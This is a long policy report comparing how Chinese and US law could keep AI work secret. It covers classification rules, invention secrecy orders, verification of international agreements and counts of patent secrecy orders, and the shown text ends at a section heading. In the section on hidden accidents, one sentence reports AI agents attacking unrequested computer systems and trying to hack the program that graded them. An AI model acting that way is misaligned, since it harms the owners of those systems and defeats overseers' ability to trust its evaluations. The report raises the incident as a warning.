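# State secrecy over AI in China and the United States: classification, invention secrecy and the power to compel

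## How governments keep technology secret, and what it means to hide AI work

State secrecy means that a government limits who may know something and punishes people who pass it on. Governments first applied it to things like troop movements and codes, and over the past century they have extended it to science and engineering. China and the United States, which build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence, both have secrecy laws, and in 2026 both used state powers to control who could obtain AI models. Private companies do most of the AI work, and they keep their own secrets for commercial reasons.

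In *Secrecy in Three Acts*, the historian Galison (2010) traces the growth of American secrecy through its statutes. The Espionage Act of 1917 protected things like dockyards, ships and code books, while the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted a whole field of knowledge. Radar was the other great technical secret of the Second World War, alongside the atomic bomb, but each side countered the other's equipment so quickly that a leading radar set of 1943 was obsolete, and no longer worth protecting, in 1944. Whether AI is more like the bomb or radar is an open question. Secrecy is expensive, and it may not be worthwhile if rivals reinvent the secret within months.

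### The main tools

Classification is a formal government decision that a piece of information is secret. An official judges that disclosure would harm national security and assigns a level such as Secret or Top Secret. After that, only people who have a clearance and need the information for their work may hold it. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background check, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. Companies also need clearances before they can take on secret government work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* describes the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for unauthorized disclosure in the United States. The corresponding term in Chinese law is "state secret", which means information on national security or interests that officials designate by legal procedure and that only a limited group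 may know for a set time.

Information can be a trade secret without any official's involvement. It must have commercial value because competitors lack it, and its owner must take reasonable care to protect it. Examples include a recipe, a customer list and the settings of an AI training run. The owner can sue anyone who steals the secret, but has no claim against a competitor who works out the same thing independently.

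The owner of a trade secret can also publish it at any time, which is the biggest difference between a company's secrecy and a state's. For example, trade secret law would not stop OpenAI from posting its model weights online, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and let whoever holds them run it. People who hold classified information are not free to publish it, even if they wrote it themselves. Outsiders with legal authority can also get a company's secrets more easily than a state's. A court can order a firm to hand over its files, whereas a government has a large say over which judges and legislators see classified material.

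An export control forbids transferring goods, technology or access to foreigners, or requires a licence to do so. It does not make anything secret at home, so an American engineer may read material that a Chinese engineer may not. The best-known case in AI is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. The same testimony describes a company rule with a similar aim. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused its models to any firm, anywhere, whose majority owners have their headquarters in China or another restricted region. Unlike an export control, this rule is one Anthropic can drop at any time.

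Prior restraint is a government ban on publication before it happens. The First Amendment encyclopedia of Middle Tennessee State University traces the American doctrine against it to *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred malicious or defamatory publications. Forty years later, the government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost by six votes to three. The Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) holds that any such ban faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". The presumption is not absolute, and it applies only to bans in advance, so the government may still prosecute people for what they have published.

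### Hidden from whom, and hidden what

"Opacity" here means that AI work is hidden from somebody, but people arguing about secret AI often don't specify from whom. Most often, the work is hidden from the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, how much data went into them or how long training took, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Fudan University, drawing on the same report, notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rating of how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

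Hiding from a rival state is harder, because rival states have spies and satellites. Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment is the standard example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that satellite images and documents from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency in that case.

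AI work can also be hidden from domestic overseers, the legislators, courts, auditors and regulators who check it. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) forbade officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, which suggests that officials are tempted to do so.

Hiding AI work from one of these audiences does not guarantee that it stays hidden from the others. If a laboratory conceals an accident from its own regulator and a foreign intelligence service breaks in, the rival state knows more than the regulator does.

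What a government hides also matters. At the extreme, it hides a project's existence, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, its effort to build the atomic bomb, before August 1945. A government can also reveal that a project exists and keep other details secret. After the bombing of Japan, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, but kept many of its methods secret. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that one reason for publishing the report was to clearly separate what people could repeat from what stayed under control.

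AI companies now guard their methods more widely than anything else. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the Stanford HAI count, 80 were released without their training code. For 45 of the 95, customers could query the model over the internet but never held the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer may still disclose nothing about the training data.

A government can keep a model's capabilities secret even when the model itself is well known. An executive order of June 2026 began setting up a classified process for evaluating the cyber abilities of leading American models. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this process as voluntary, contested and incomplete. Under such a process, only people with security clearances learn how a model performed in the tests.

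Accidents are the remaining category. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, discusses one that became public, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. He treats it as a warning to every AI company. If it had happened inside a secret project, other developers might have learned nothing from it. Governments have started to take an interest in this kind of secrecy between states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

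### Who builds frontier models in late 2026

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American contest at that level as largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. American frontier companies mostly do not release their models' weights. China has dozens of developers and is a major force in open-weight models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a model that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa) reports that more developers are arriving from other parts of the technology industry. Chinese models are behind the American ones, possibly by up to nine months, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are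 under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

Gul adds that Chinese models tend to "emerge out of nowhere" and often catch even experienced China watchers off guard. Some of this surprise probably comes from obscurity rather than concealment, since many companies were at work, several of them known for something else, and outsiders were not watching the right ones.

Nearly all of these developers are private firms or parts of them. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. The United States produced 50 of the models and China produced 30. Stanford HAI takes these figures from the research group Epoch AI, whose hand-picked list can include only models that its compilers have heard of.

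The main legal question is how far a state can reach information that a company produced without government money, contracts or data. American officials faced this question at the start of the atomic age. At a Senate hearing in February 1946, which Galison quotes, the chairman asked whether the government could get hold of a patent if a person or company did atomic work at its own expense. The government's patent adviser, Captain Robert Lavender, replied that the Espionage Act required some relation between the information and the government. The government would therefore have to go to the inventor and create that relation, which Lavender called "in effect the seizing of the invention". Congress passed a much broader rule for nuclear information later that year. AI has no equivalent rule, and ordinary American classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or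 that was produced by or for it.

### The asymmetry claim

Many people in Western debates about AI assume that China can hide frontier AI development and the United States cannot. They usually reason that Beijing can order its companies to keep quiet, while American laboratories face independent courts, a free press and employees who talk.

This claim is about what governments are able to hide. Evidence that Chinese companies publish a great deal today would not refute it, since they might stop if the government told them to. Evidence that Washington has never hidden a frontier model would not support it either, if American law would allow Washington to hide one. Testing the claim also requires specifying what is being hidden and from whom. For example, a government could be able to keep a project's existence from the public but unable to keep a model's capabilities from a rival state.

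The most visible secrecy at the moment is American companies withholding information from the public. Stanford HAI cannot fully substantiate its comparison of the computing power behind American and Chinese models, because the American developers have not reported how much they used. This does not show whether the US government could hide a project from Beijing or from Congress.

### Why it matters for an agreement on AI

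*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put it at a strategic disadvantage. If only China can cheat in secret, a weakly checked agreement favours China, and American negotiators should insist on intrusive inspection or stay out. If both countries can, Chinese negotiators have the same worry and will want the same access to American laboratories that Americans want to Chinese ones.

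Research on verification mostly assumes that the American and Chinese governments would each check on the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how they could do this, and supposes that a state might spend billions of dollars on a covert project and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, both countries would run their own verification efforts, built on their intelligence agencies, and the treaty's technical body would have to share everything it learns with both. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has American and Chinese authors, looks for ways to turn broad safety goals into claims specific enough to check, and cautions that the available methods vary in maturity.

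The larger an AI project is, the harder it is for a state to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced are traceable to the company that owns them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which leaves something like a million chips unaccounted for, a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The paper concludes that a facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would be difficult to conceal, though it cannot rule one out with full confidence. Research is harder to detect than large-scale training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that research needs relatively few chips, and that chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

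Several of these proposals rely on whistleblowers to report what satellites and chip records miss. But an engineer who tells a foreign inspector about an undeclared project may be disclosing a state secret or classified information, which secrecy laws deter with the threat of prison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore includes ways to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own state.

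### Four questions about any secrecy power

The two countries' laws differ so much in form that comparing them by name is of little use. A Chinese rule on state secrets and an American order about patents may do similar things to an AI company, or one may bind it while the other never applies. Four questions make them comparable:

1. What does the power reach? For AI the important point is whether it covers privately generated information or only what the government owns or paid for.
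2. What triggers it? It may take an official's decision, a contract that the company signed or a patent application that it filed. In the nuclear case the information only has to fall into a certain category.
3. Who can contest it, and before whom? A right to appeal is worth less if the company may not tell anyone that the dispute exists.
4. Has a government used it on AI?

The last question is the hardest to answer because a secrecy power that works well may leave no record, unlike a public threat or a published order. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none.

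## What each government may classify: China's State Secrets Law and the US classification order

Classification is the most general secrecy power in either country, and in each country one text sets out most of the rules. China's is the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), or State Secrets Law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, passed it in 1988 and revised it for the second time in February 2024, effective 1 May. The American text is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The biggest difference for AI companies is that the American order covers only information with some tie to the government, while the Chinese law has no such limit.

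### What counts as a state secret in China

A matter becomes a state secret in China only when officials designate it. Article 13 of the State Secrets Law requires them to do so if the matter falls within a listed field and a leak might harm the country's security and interests in politics, the economy, defence, foreign affairs or a similar field. The listed fields are major policy decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, state security and criminal investigation, and anything else the National Administration of State Secrets Protection adds. An AI model could therefore qualify for its economic importance, even if it has no military use.

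In practice officials work from more detailed lists. The secrecy agency draws these up, alone or with the ministry concerned, and the Central Military Commission handles the military ones. Under the agency's *Provisions on the Administration of State Secret Classification* (2025), in force since May 2025, each list gives the name of each secret matter, its level, its longest term, who may know it and which tier of government produces it. Officials may not choose a higher or lower level than the list gives. But the agency circulates the lists only among those concerned, and a list can itself be a state secret. Outsiders cannot look up whether a list includes, for example, methods for training large language models, so it is hard to know how much of AI the law already covers.

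Chinese officials could bring a new AI technique under the State Secrets Law in about a month without rewriting any list. Under the State Council's *Regulation on the Implementation of the Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in force since 1 September 2024, a body that finds an unlisted matter that seems to meet the law's test must choose a provisional secrecy level, protect the matter and report it within ten working days. The secrecy agency or its provincial office then has ten working days to decide.

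China's State Secrets Law has three levels of classification. A matter is top secret if a leak would do especially serious harm, secret if the harm would be serious, and confidential if there would be some harm. The maximum terms are 30, 20 and 10 years, unless other rules provide otherwise. Under the 2025 classification rules, a matter may be classified indefinitely only where a list allows it.

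Central and provincial organs may classify at all three levels, and organs of larger cities may classify at the lower two. They can also authorise other bodies to classify, normally for up to five years, and those bodies may not pass the authority on. In *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, the law firm WilmerHale objected to a clause that allows further delegation in special circumstances, arguing that it would leave companies unsure what was secret and make them censor themselves. Another law firm, MoFo, took the clause to cover urgent cases in *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*. The 2025 rules, which came later, suggest a more bureaucratic purpose. They let the secrecy agency grant the authority when a body has no superior organ, when no ministry is clearly responsible for it, when its secrets span several fields, or when the agency sees some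 other need. A private AI company has no superior organ, so this route could apply to one that regularly produced state secrets.

The 2024 revision also wrote the Communist Party's leadership of secrecy work into the law. It puts the Party's central secrecy body in charge of strategy, policy and coordinating major matters, and leaves individual classification decisions to the organs and the secrecy agency. WilmerHale's conclusion that a Party body now determines what constitutes a state secret goes further than this wording, but it is hard to imagine an official refusing that body a classification it wanted.

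### Whether a private firm's result can become a state secret

The rules that matter most for AI predate the 2024 revision. They are the *Provisions on Secrecy in Science and Technology* (2015), which the Ministry of Science and Technology and the secrecy agency issued to replace rules from 1995, and nothing seems to have replaced the Provisions since. They define a science and technology secret the same way the State Secrets Law defines state secrets in general, and they apply that definition to plans, programmes, projects and results, whether or not the government funded them.

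Under China's rules, a result should become a state secret if leaking it could weaken defence or public order, reduce the country's international competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term economic and social development, or damage China's reputation, rights and foreign relations. The method behind a leading AI model would plausibly meet the competitiveness test. The rules also list what officials should protect within a secret project, including its research goals, technical route, and key know-how, parameters and processes, which together make up nearly all of a recipe for training a frontier model.

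Chinese officials may not classify a result that is already public in China or abroad, or one whose spread they cannot effectively control. This protects much of what Chinese AI companies have done so far. If a company has posted a model's weights for anyone to download, officials cannot later make those weights a state secret, but they could still classify the company's next model before its release.

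Whoever produced the result starts the procedure. A company with a result that needs classifying must first protect it. If the company has no authority to classify, it asks its superior organ. If it has no superior, it asks the ministry responsible for its line of business or, if there is no such ministry, the science and technology department of its province. An individual inventor also asks the provincial department, after an evaluation has found the result mature and reliable. If the technology needs official approval before it can go on the market, the request goes to the ministry that grants the approval.

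So a private firm's own result can apparently become a state secret. But the 2025 classification rules bar officials from designating trade secrets as state secrets. A company's unpublished training recipe is a trade secret in the ordinary sense, so a literal reading of the ban would exempt nearly everything that a private AI developer keeps to itself. That reading seems too broad, because the 2015 science rules direct officials to classify results that give China a competitive edge, and such results usually have commercial value too. The ban may only be meant to stop officials from using state secrecy to protect ordinary business information, such as prices and customer lists. None of the rules specifies which category applies when information fits both, so officials would have to decide.

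It is also uncertain whether the government could classify a result when the company has not asked. Under the 2025 rules, a ministry that finds a body below it has classified something wrongly may order a correction or make the decision itself. This power applies to state organs and to "units" involved with state secrets. WilmerHale reads the law's organisational duties as applying to every organisation, regardless of who owns it or whether it is likely to see a secret. MoFo thinks the law mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets, and the definition in Article 7 supports this reading. An AI company with no government work could therefore argue that it is not a "unit". I doubt this argument would help it much, because the 2015 rules oblige anyone who produces a classifiable result to protect and report it, and Article 5 of the law puts a duty of secrecy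 on all enterprises and citizens.

Under the implementing regulation, a company that disagrees with the officials' decision can object to the body that classified the matter, and then to the secrecy agency's provincial or national office. Until the objection is resolved, the company must protect the matter at the highest level either side has claimed. Neither the law nor the rules made under it require the company's consent, provide for an appeal to a court or offer the company compensation, which is reserved for staff whose rights suffer because of secrecy.

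If the company's work were classified, it would need the classifying body's approval under the 2015 science rules to transfer the result to another Chinese firm. It would need permission from a ministry, or from a province if the result were classified at the lowest level, to export the result, use it in a business abroad or work on it with a foreign company. It could not publish the result, and in principle could not employ foreigners on a secret project. Any patent would have to be a secret one, which the next section covers.

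Training data could also bring a company under the law. Under the 2025 rules, data can become secret in bulk even if each item is harmless. If a collection reaches a certain precision or scale and meets the law's test, the body that holds it must protect it and report it to the responsible ministry, even if it does not appear on any list. The rules do not give a threshold, so it is unclear whether an ordinary training set would qualify.

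### The people who hold secrets

The State Secrets Law sorts people whose jobs involve state secrets into core, important and general classes. Their employer vets them before they start, and they sign a promise of secrecy. They need approval to leave the country, and officials must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. The implementing regulation also requires them to take secrecy training before they go and to report on what they do abroad.

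People who leave designated secret posts enter a cooling-off period during which the rules restrict both new jobs and foreign travel. Geotechnopolit's comparison of the old and new articles, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, shows that the 2010 version restricted only jobs. The duty to keep the secrets continues after the period ends. A later section covers China's 2026 exit rules for AI staff, which are separate.

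Secrecy can also harm researchers' careers. Under the 2015 science rules, scientists in secret posts must get a secrecy review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or join an academic exchange. To limit this harm, the rules forbid institutions to hold unpublished work against a scientist when awarding prizes and titles, and require them to judge fairly any paper that could not be published because of secrecy.

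Most penalties in the law are administrative. Staff face discipline for acts such as sending secrets over the internet without protection, discussing them in private messages or carrying them abroad without approval, and the authorities can confiscate any illegal gains. A company with a licence for secret work can lose it. Internet platforms that fail to deal with a leak or to cooperate with an investigation face fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. Conduct that amounts to a crime carries criminal liability, but the law does not set prison terms itself. Officials who classify too much or too little can also be disciplined if the consequences are serious.

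Article 64 adds a weaker category called "work secrets". These are matters that an organ or unit produces or obtains while doing its job, that are not state secrets, and whose leak would have some adverse effect. WilmerHale considers the term open to arbitrary or expansive interpretation, and worries that it could cover information that companies gather through ordinary research and due diligence. Asia Times (2024) reported a similar concern from the president of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, that the scope of sensitive information seemed to be growing. Geotechnopolit replies that the category binds mainly government staff, that civil servants have had to keep work secrets since a 2005 law, and that the United States protects "controlled unclassified information" in much the same way. The implementing regulation, issued after these comments, mostly supports the reply. It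 has each central organ define the work secrets of its own field, and the only punishment it sets for a leak is discipline for the staff responsible. However, because work secrets include matters that an organ obtains, a document that an AI developer gives to a regulator could become one. Article 64 would then keep the regulator's copy from the public, but would not stop the developer from publishing its own.

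### The American order and the private model

Under Executive Order 13526, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or... under the control of" the government. It must fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific, technological and economic matters and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, where these relate to national security. The official must also expect a leak to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

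An American company might train a model with its own money and chips, on data it collected itself, and then find in internal tests that the model can help people build weapons. This case would easily meet the category and damage conditions but fail the ownership condition, so no official could classify the weights, the training method or the test results, however great the danger.

Government involvement can bring work on a private model within the US classification order. If an agency pays for a version of the model, that version is produced for the government and can be classified. If government staff test the model, their findings are government information and can be classified even though the model cannot. Under the Obama order, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees who produce something they think needs classifying must also protect it and send it to the responsible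 agency, which has 30 days to decide. The Chinese procedure is similar, but the American one covers only those who already have a relationship with an agency.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. This does little to protect a frontier developer, though people sometimes treat it as the main protection for AI research, because work on a leading model is often not basic research and is often clearly related to national security. The bar is more useful to a university scientist with a federal grant, whose results might otherwise count as produced for the government. The ownership condition provides nearly all the protection for private companies.

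A president could delete the ownership condition by signing a new order. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) that executive orders govern American classification almost entirely, with nuclear information as the most notable exception. It is much less clear that the new order would bind a company that had never taken government money or signed a secrecy agreement. Executive orders direct the government's own officials, while criminal penalties come from Congress. A ban on publication would also face the courts' presumption against prior restraint. The government would probably need a statute to reach private AI work reliably, as it did for nuclear information in 1946.

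### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Matters bearing on national security or interests, including economic and scientific ones, whoever produced them | Eight categories of national security information, and only if the government owns or controls it or it was produced by or for the government |
| Decision-maker | Central and provincial organs, larger cities for the lower two levels, and bodies they authorise | The president, vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority |
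| Duration | Up to 30, 20 or 10 years by level, or indefinite where a list allows it | Normally 10 years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions |
| Declassification | Yearly review; automatic at the end of the term unless extended | Automatic on a set date or event, unless extended |
| Appeal | Organs and units object to the classifying body, then to the secrecy agency | Authorised holders challenge the agency, then go to an interagency panel |
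| Punishment | Discipline, confiscation and loss of licences, with crimes left to criminal law | Administrative sanctions under the order, with criminal and civil penalties under statutes |

In practice, both countries keep information secret for longer than their classification terms suggest. Asia Times reported in 2024 that China had yet to declassify any of its classified political documents. American releases can stall for decades, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, largely because the National Archives must send files back to the agencies that wrote them, which may pass parts on to other agencies. Even the standard ten years is very long for AI. OpenAI had not released its first GPT model ten years ago, so a frontier model classified today would be mainly of historical interest when its secrecy expired.

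The two systems treat doubt differently. An American official is supposed to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and to choose the lower level if the doubt is about the level. In China, a body that is in doubt protects the matter first and then asks for a decision. The American rule has limited force because the order, by its own terms, creates no rights that a court can enforce.

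As written, the Chinese rules on leaked information are more lenient than the American ones. The 2015 science rules require officials to lift secrecy early once a scientific secret has spread too widely to be contained. Under the American order, leaked information does not automatically lose its classification. American officials with clearances might still have to treat a classified training method as secret after it appeared on a public website.

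Neither appeal process is independent of the government, but the American one does more to separate classification from review. It guarantees review by an impartial official or panel, forbids retaliation against people who bring a challenge, and allows an appeal outside the agency. Only authorised holders of the information can use it, which excludes journalists and most AI researchers. In China, the secrecy agency helps to write the lists and settles disputes about them. In leak investigations, the same agency or its provincial office also certifies whether the information was a state secret. An engineer who honestly believed that a result was unclassified would therefore depend on that agency's judgment.

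### Whether either government has used these powers on AI

There is no documented public case in which either government classified an AI result that a private company had produced entirely on its own.

The public evidence from China is about AI in general. When China revised the law in 2024, its secrecy agency said in an official interview, translated by Geotechnopolit, that AI, big data and cloud computing were reasons to improve secrecy technology. That statement concerns how to protect secrets and does not mean that AI research had become secret. Asia Times described the revision as expanding the law's coverage to high technology industries, but science and technology secrets had their own rules long before 2024. In an April 2026 commentary for National Security Education Day, Ren (2026) argued that secrecy work must extend wherever national security does. This suggests that AI would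 get no special exemption, although a commentary does not classify anything.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memo of June 2026 directed US agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. Agencies can help a company keep out spies without classifying its model. Classified testing of models' cyber abilities comes closer to classifying a model, but the secret there is what the government learns about the model (discussed in a later section).

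Official statistics are too limited to settle the matter. The latest government-wide US figures are for 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million derivative ones, in which people carried existing classifications over into new documents. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that the office that collects the figures stopped publishing them because the agencies' data were so poor. Chinese bodies report their classification decisions to the secrecy agency each year, but the 2025 rules do not require anyone to publish the totals.

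The lack of known cases is somewhat better evidence that none have occurred in the United States than that none have occurred in China. An American company ordered to treat its privately funded model as classified would have a strong legal objection and a good reason to go to court. A Chinese company would have to take its objection to the secrecy agency, and might commit an offence by telling anyone else what the dispute was about.

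## Secrecy orders on patents in the United States and China

The American classification order cannot cover a discovery that a company made with its own money, but the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can if the company applies for a patent on it. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time in exchange for publishing how it works. Under the Act, the government can withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. China has a similar power, but it grants the patent and keeps it secret. Neither country's power works well on AI developers that don't apply for patents, and the leading developers keep many of their most valuable methods as trade secrets.

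### How an American secrecy order works

Congress first allowed secrecy orders on patents in 1917, but only in wartime. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, now sections 181 to 188 of title 35 of the US Code, extended them into peacetime. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) is still the most thorough public study of the system. It found that Congress had never explained why the country needed such orders in peacetime.

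Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (the Patent Office) first check every new application against lists of sensitive technology that the defence agencies supply. About 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this work, spending little more than two minutes on each application, according to a union court filing described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The union had a reason to make the work sound minor, because the White House had cited the same screening as national security work to justify an order removing the examiners' bargaining rights (GovExec, 2025).

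Outsiders know little about what is on the lists. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group that has tracked the system for years, found that in the 1970s agencies wanted to review solar cells more than 20% efficient, which are now ordinary commercial products.

If an examiner thinks that disclosure might harm national security, the Patent Office shows the application to the defence agencies. *Patent Security Reviews*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), says that DTSA circulates the application to the military services and sends back their combined recommendation. The last full account of how many applications pass each stage is for fiscal 1979. Of 107,409 applications that year, the Patent Office referred 4,829 and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that arrived with classification markings because they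 came from the government or one of its contractors.

An agency can demand a secrecy order on a private invention if it believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The Patent Office must then issue the order, even if it disagrees. No judge approves it, and the inventor has no hearing beforehand. If the government has a property interest in the invention, it is enough that disclosure "might" be detrimental. Both tests are looser than the one for classification, since neither requires the agency to describe the damage.

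The difference between "would" and "might" could matter to an AI company that does some government work. A property interest can be less than full ownership, but by 1980 no court had settled whether the non-exclusive licence that the government often receives under a research contract counts as one. If it does, an agency that paid for part of a company's research would find it easier to get a secrecy order on the results.

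USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest bans disclosures that would amount to an illegal export, but lets the inventor use the information fairly widely and apply for patents in certain countries. The second requires the inventor to handle classified technical data like any other classified material. The third is a general order for other cases.

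A strict secrecy order can end a business deal. David Pelton Moore, who had invented a rubber-based explosive, was negotiating with the United Mine Workers to finance its production when he came under an order in 1956. The order barred him from describing the invention to anyone who did not already know about it, and the union lost interest. An AI company under a similar order might need a permit to explain its method to a newly hired engineer.

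An inventor cannot end a secrecy order by withdrawing the application, because the Patent Office treats the order as covering the invention itself. The office continues to examine the application until it is ready to grant a patent, and then stops.

Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times by confirming that the national interest still requires it. Orders need no renewal during a war or a national emergency declared by the president. President Truman declared such an emergency in December 1950, and largely because of it, orders stayed in force without yearly review until March 1979.

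Inventors also cannot avoid the system by filing abroad first. Under the Act, as reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to seek a foreign patent until six months after filing there. Filing a US application counts as asking for the licence. An inventor who files abroad without a required licence can lose the US patent, and doing so wilfully is a crime. NATO countries enforce each other's secrecy orders, so an inventor under a US order can apply for a patent in an allied country only if the invention stays secret there too.

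The maximum penalty for wilfully disclosing an invention under a secrecy order, or for wilfully filing abroad without a licence, is a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Patent Office can also declare a disclosed invention abandoned, and the inventor then loses any claim to compensation. As of 1980, the government had never prosecuted anyone for breaking a secrecy order.

### Contesting an order and getting paid

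An inventor who objects to an order must first petition the Patent Office, which passes the petition to the agency that requested the order. The inventor can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and each order was lifted before the Secretary decided. The Patent Office now expects about five petitions a year to lift an order, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. Most orders cover government-sponsored inventions, so many of the owners probably don't want to object.

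The Act does not provide for a court to review whether an order is justified. The patent attorney Hansen (2026) tells inventors in *Your patent sucks* that they cannot sue to have an order lifted. An inventor might still be able to challenge an order on constitutional grounds, because an order on a private inventor is a form of prior restraint. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls such orders "constitutionally suspect" for this reason. But no court had ruled on the point by 1980, and the best-known later case settled before a judge could rule on it.

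Inventors can ask for compensation once the Patent Office has found that it would have granted a patent without the order. The agency that requested the order decides how much would be fair. If the inventor rejects its offer, the agency may pay up to 75% of that amount, and the inventor can sue for more. But to show a loss, the inventor needs evidence that somebody wanted to buy the invention, and the order may forbid showing it to buyers.

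Few people have claimed compensation. From 1945 to 1980 the Defense Department received 29 claims, roughly one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested, and it rejected ten of them outright. The large payments went to large companies. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961 for a radar invention, with further licence fees to follow, but the money was mostly for the government's use of the invention, not for the harm caused by secrecy. Defence officials told the committee's staff that they paid nothing for secrecy alone if the government was the only likely customer and had not used the invention.

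Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married California couple, had a more typical experience. In 2007 they applied for a patent on a way to protect aircraft by spraying fluid at heat-seeking missiles. According to Breaking Silence Press' *The Patent That Disappeared* (2026), they received a secrecy order in January 2009 and learned in 2011 that the invention was patentable. The Air Force rejected their claim for compensation, so they sued in 2014, arguing among other things that the order violated the First Amendment. The document index in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists a $63,000 settlement in December 2015, while Breaking Silence Press reports that the case ended in a confidential settlement in 2017. The index is more convincing because it identifies the court document by date and amount.

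### How many orders there are

The table below draws on the Patent Office's sheets and on *Invention Secrecy Activity* by the Federation of American Scientists, which obtains yearly figures from the Patent Office under the Freedom of Information Act. A "John Doe" order covers a private invention in which the government has no property interest, so an order on a privately funded AI method would be a John Doe order. American fiscal years end on 30 September.

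| Fiscal year | Orders in force | New orders | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 5,241 | 143 | 11 |
| 2013 | 5,445 | 139 | 21 |
| 2015 | 5,579 | 95 | 15 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 39 |
| 2019 | 5,878 | 88 | 48 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 (reported) | 6,543 | 102 | 18 |

The 2025 figures are less certain than the others. Breaking Silence Press attributes them to the Federation of American Scientists, whose published series ends with 2024, and no Patent Office document confirms them. They are still plausible, because they fit the 2024 total if agencies lifted about 30 orders during the year.

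The total keeps growing mainly because agencies rarely lift an order. They lifted none in 2021 and 40 in 2024. The total is now higher than at the end of 1958, when 6,149 orders were in force. Inventors may gain little when an order ends. Agencies lifted 77 orders in 2018, and the Patent Office had no record that any of those inventions had since received a patent.

None of the 356 new orders in 2024 was a John Doe order, so the increase that year does not show the government taking over more private research. The Navy asked for 168 of the orders and the Air Force for 113. By type, the largest group was the mildest, with 145 orders. The figures come with no explanation, so it is unclear whether the services were filing more inventions or reviewing them more strictly.

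John Doe orders, which are imposed on private inventors, made up 507 of the 2,271 new orders from 2005 to 2024, or a little over a fifth. The share varies a lot from year to year and was about half in 2018 and 2019. The risk to any one applicant is tiny. Squires (2026), the director of the Patent Office, told Congress that the office received about 475,000 applications in fiscal 2025. If the reported figures are right, about one in 4,700 led to a new order, and about one in 26,000 to a John Doe order.

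### The cryptography orders of 1978

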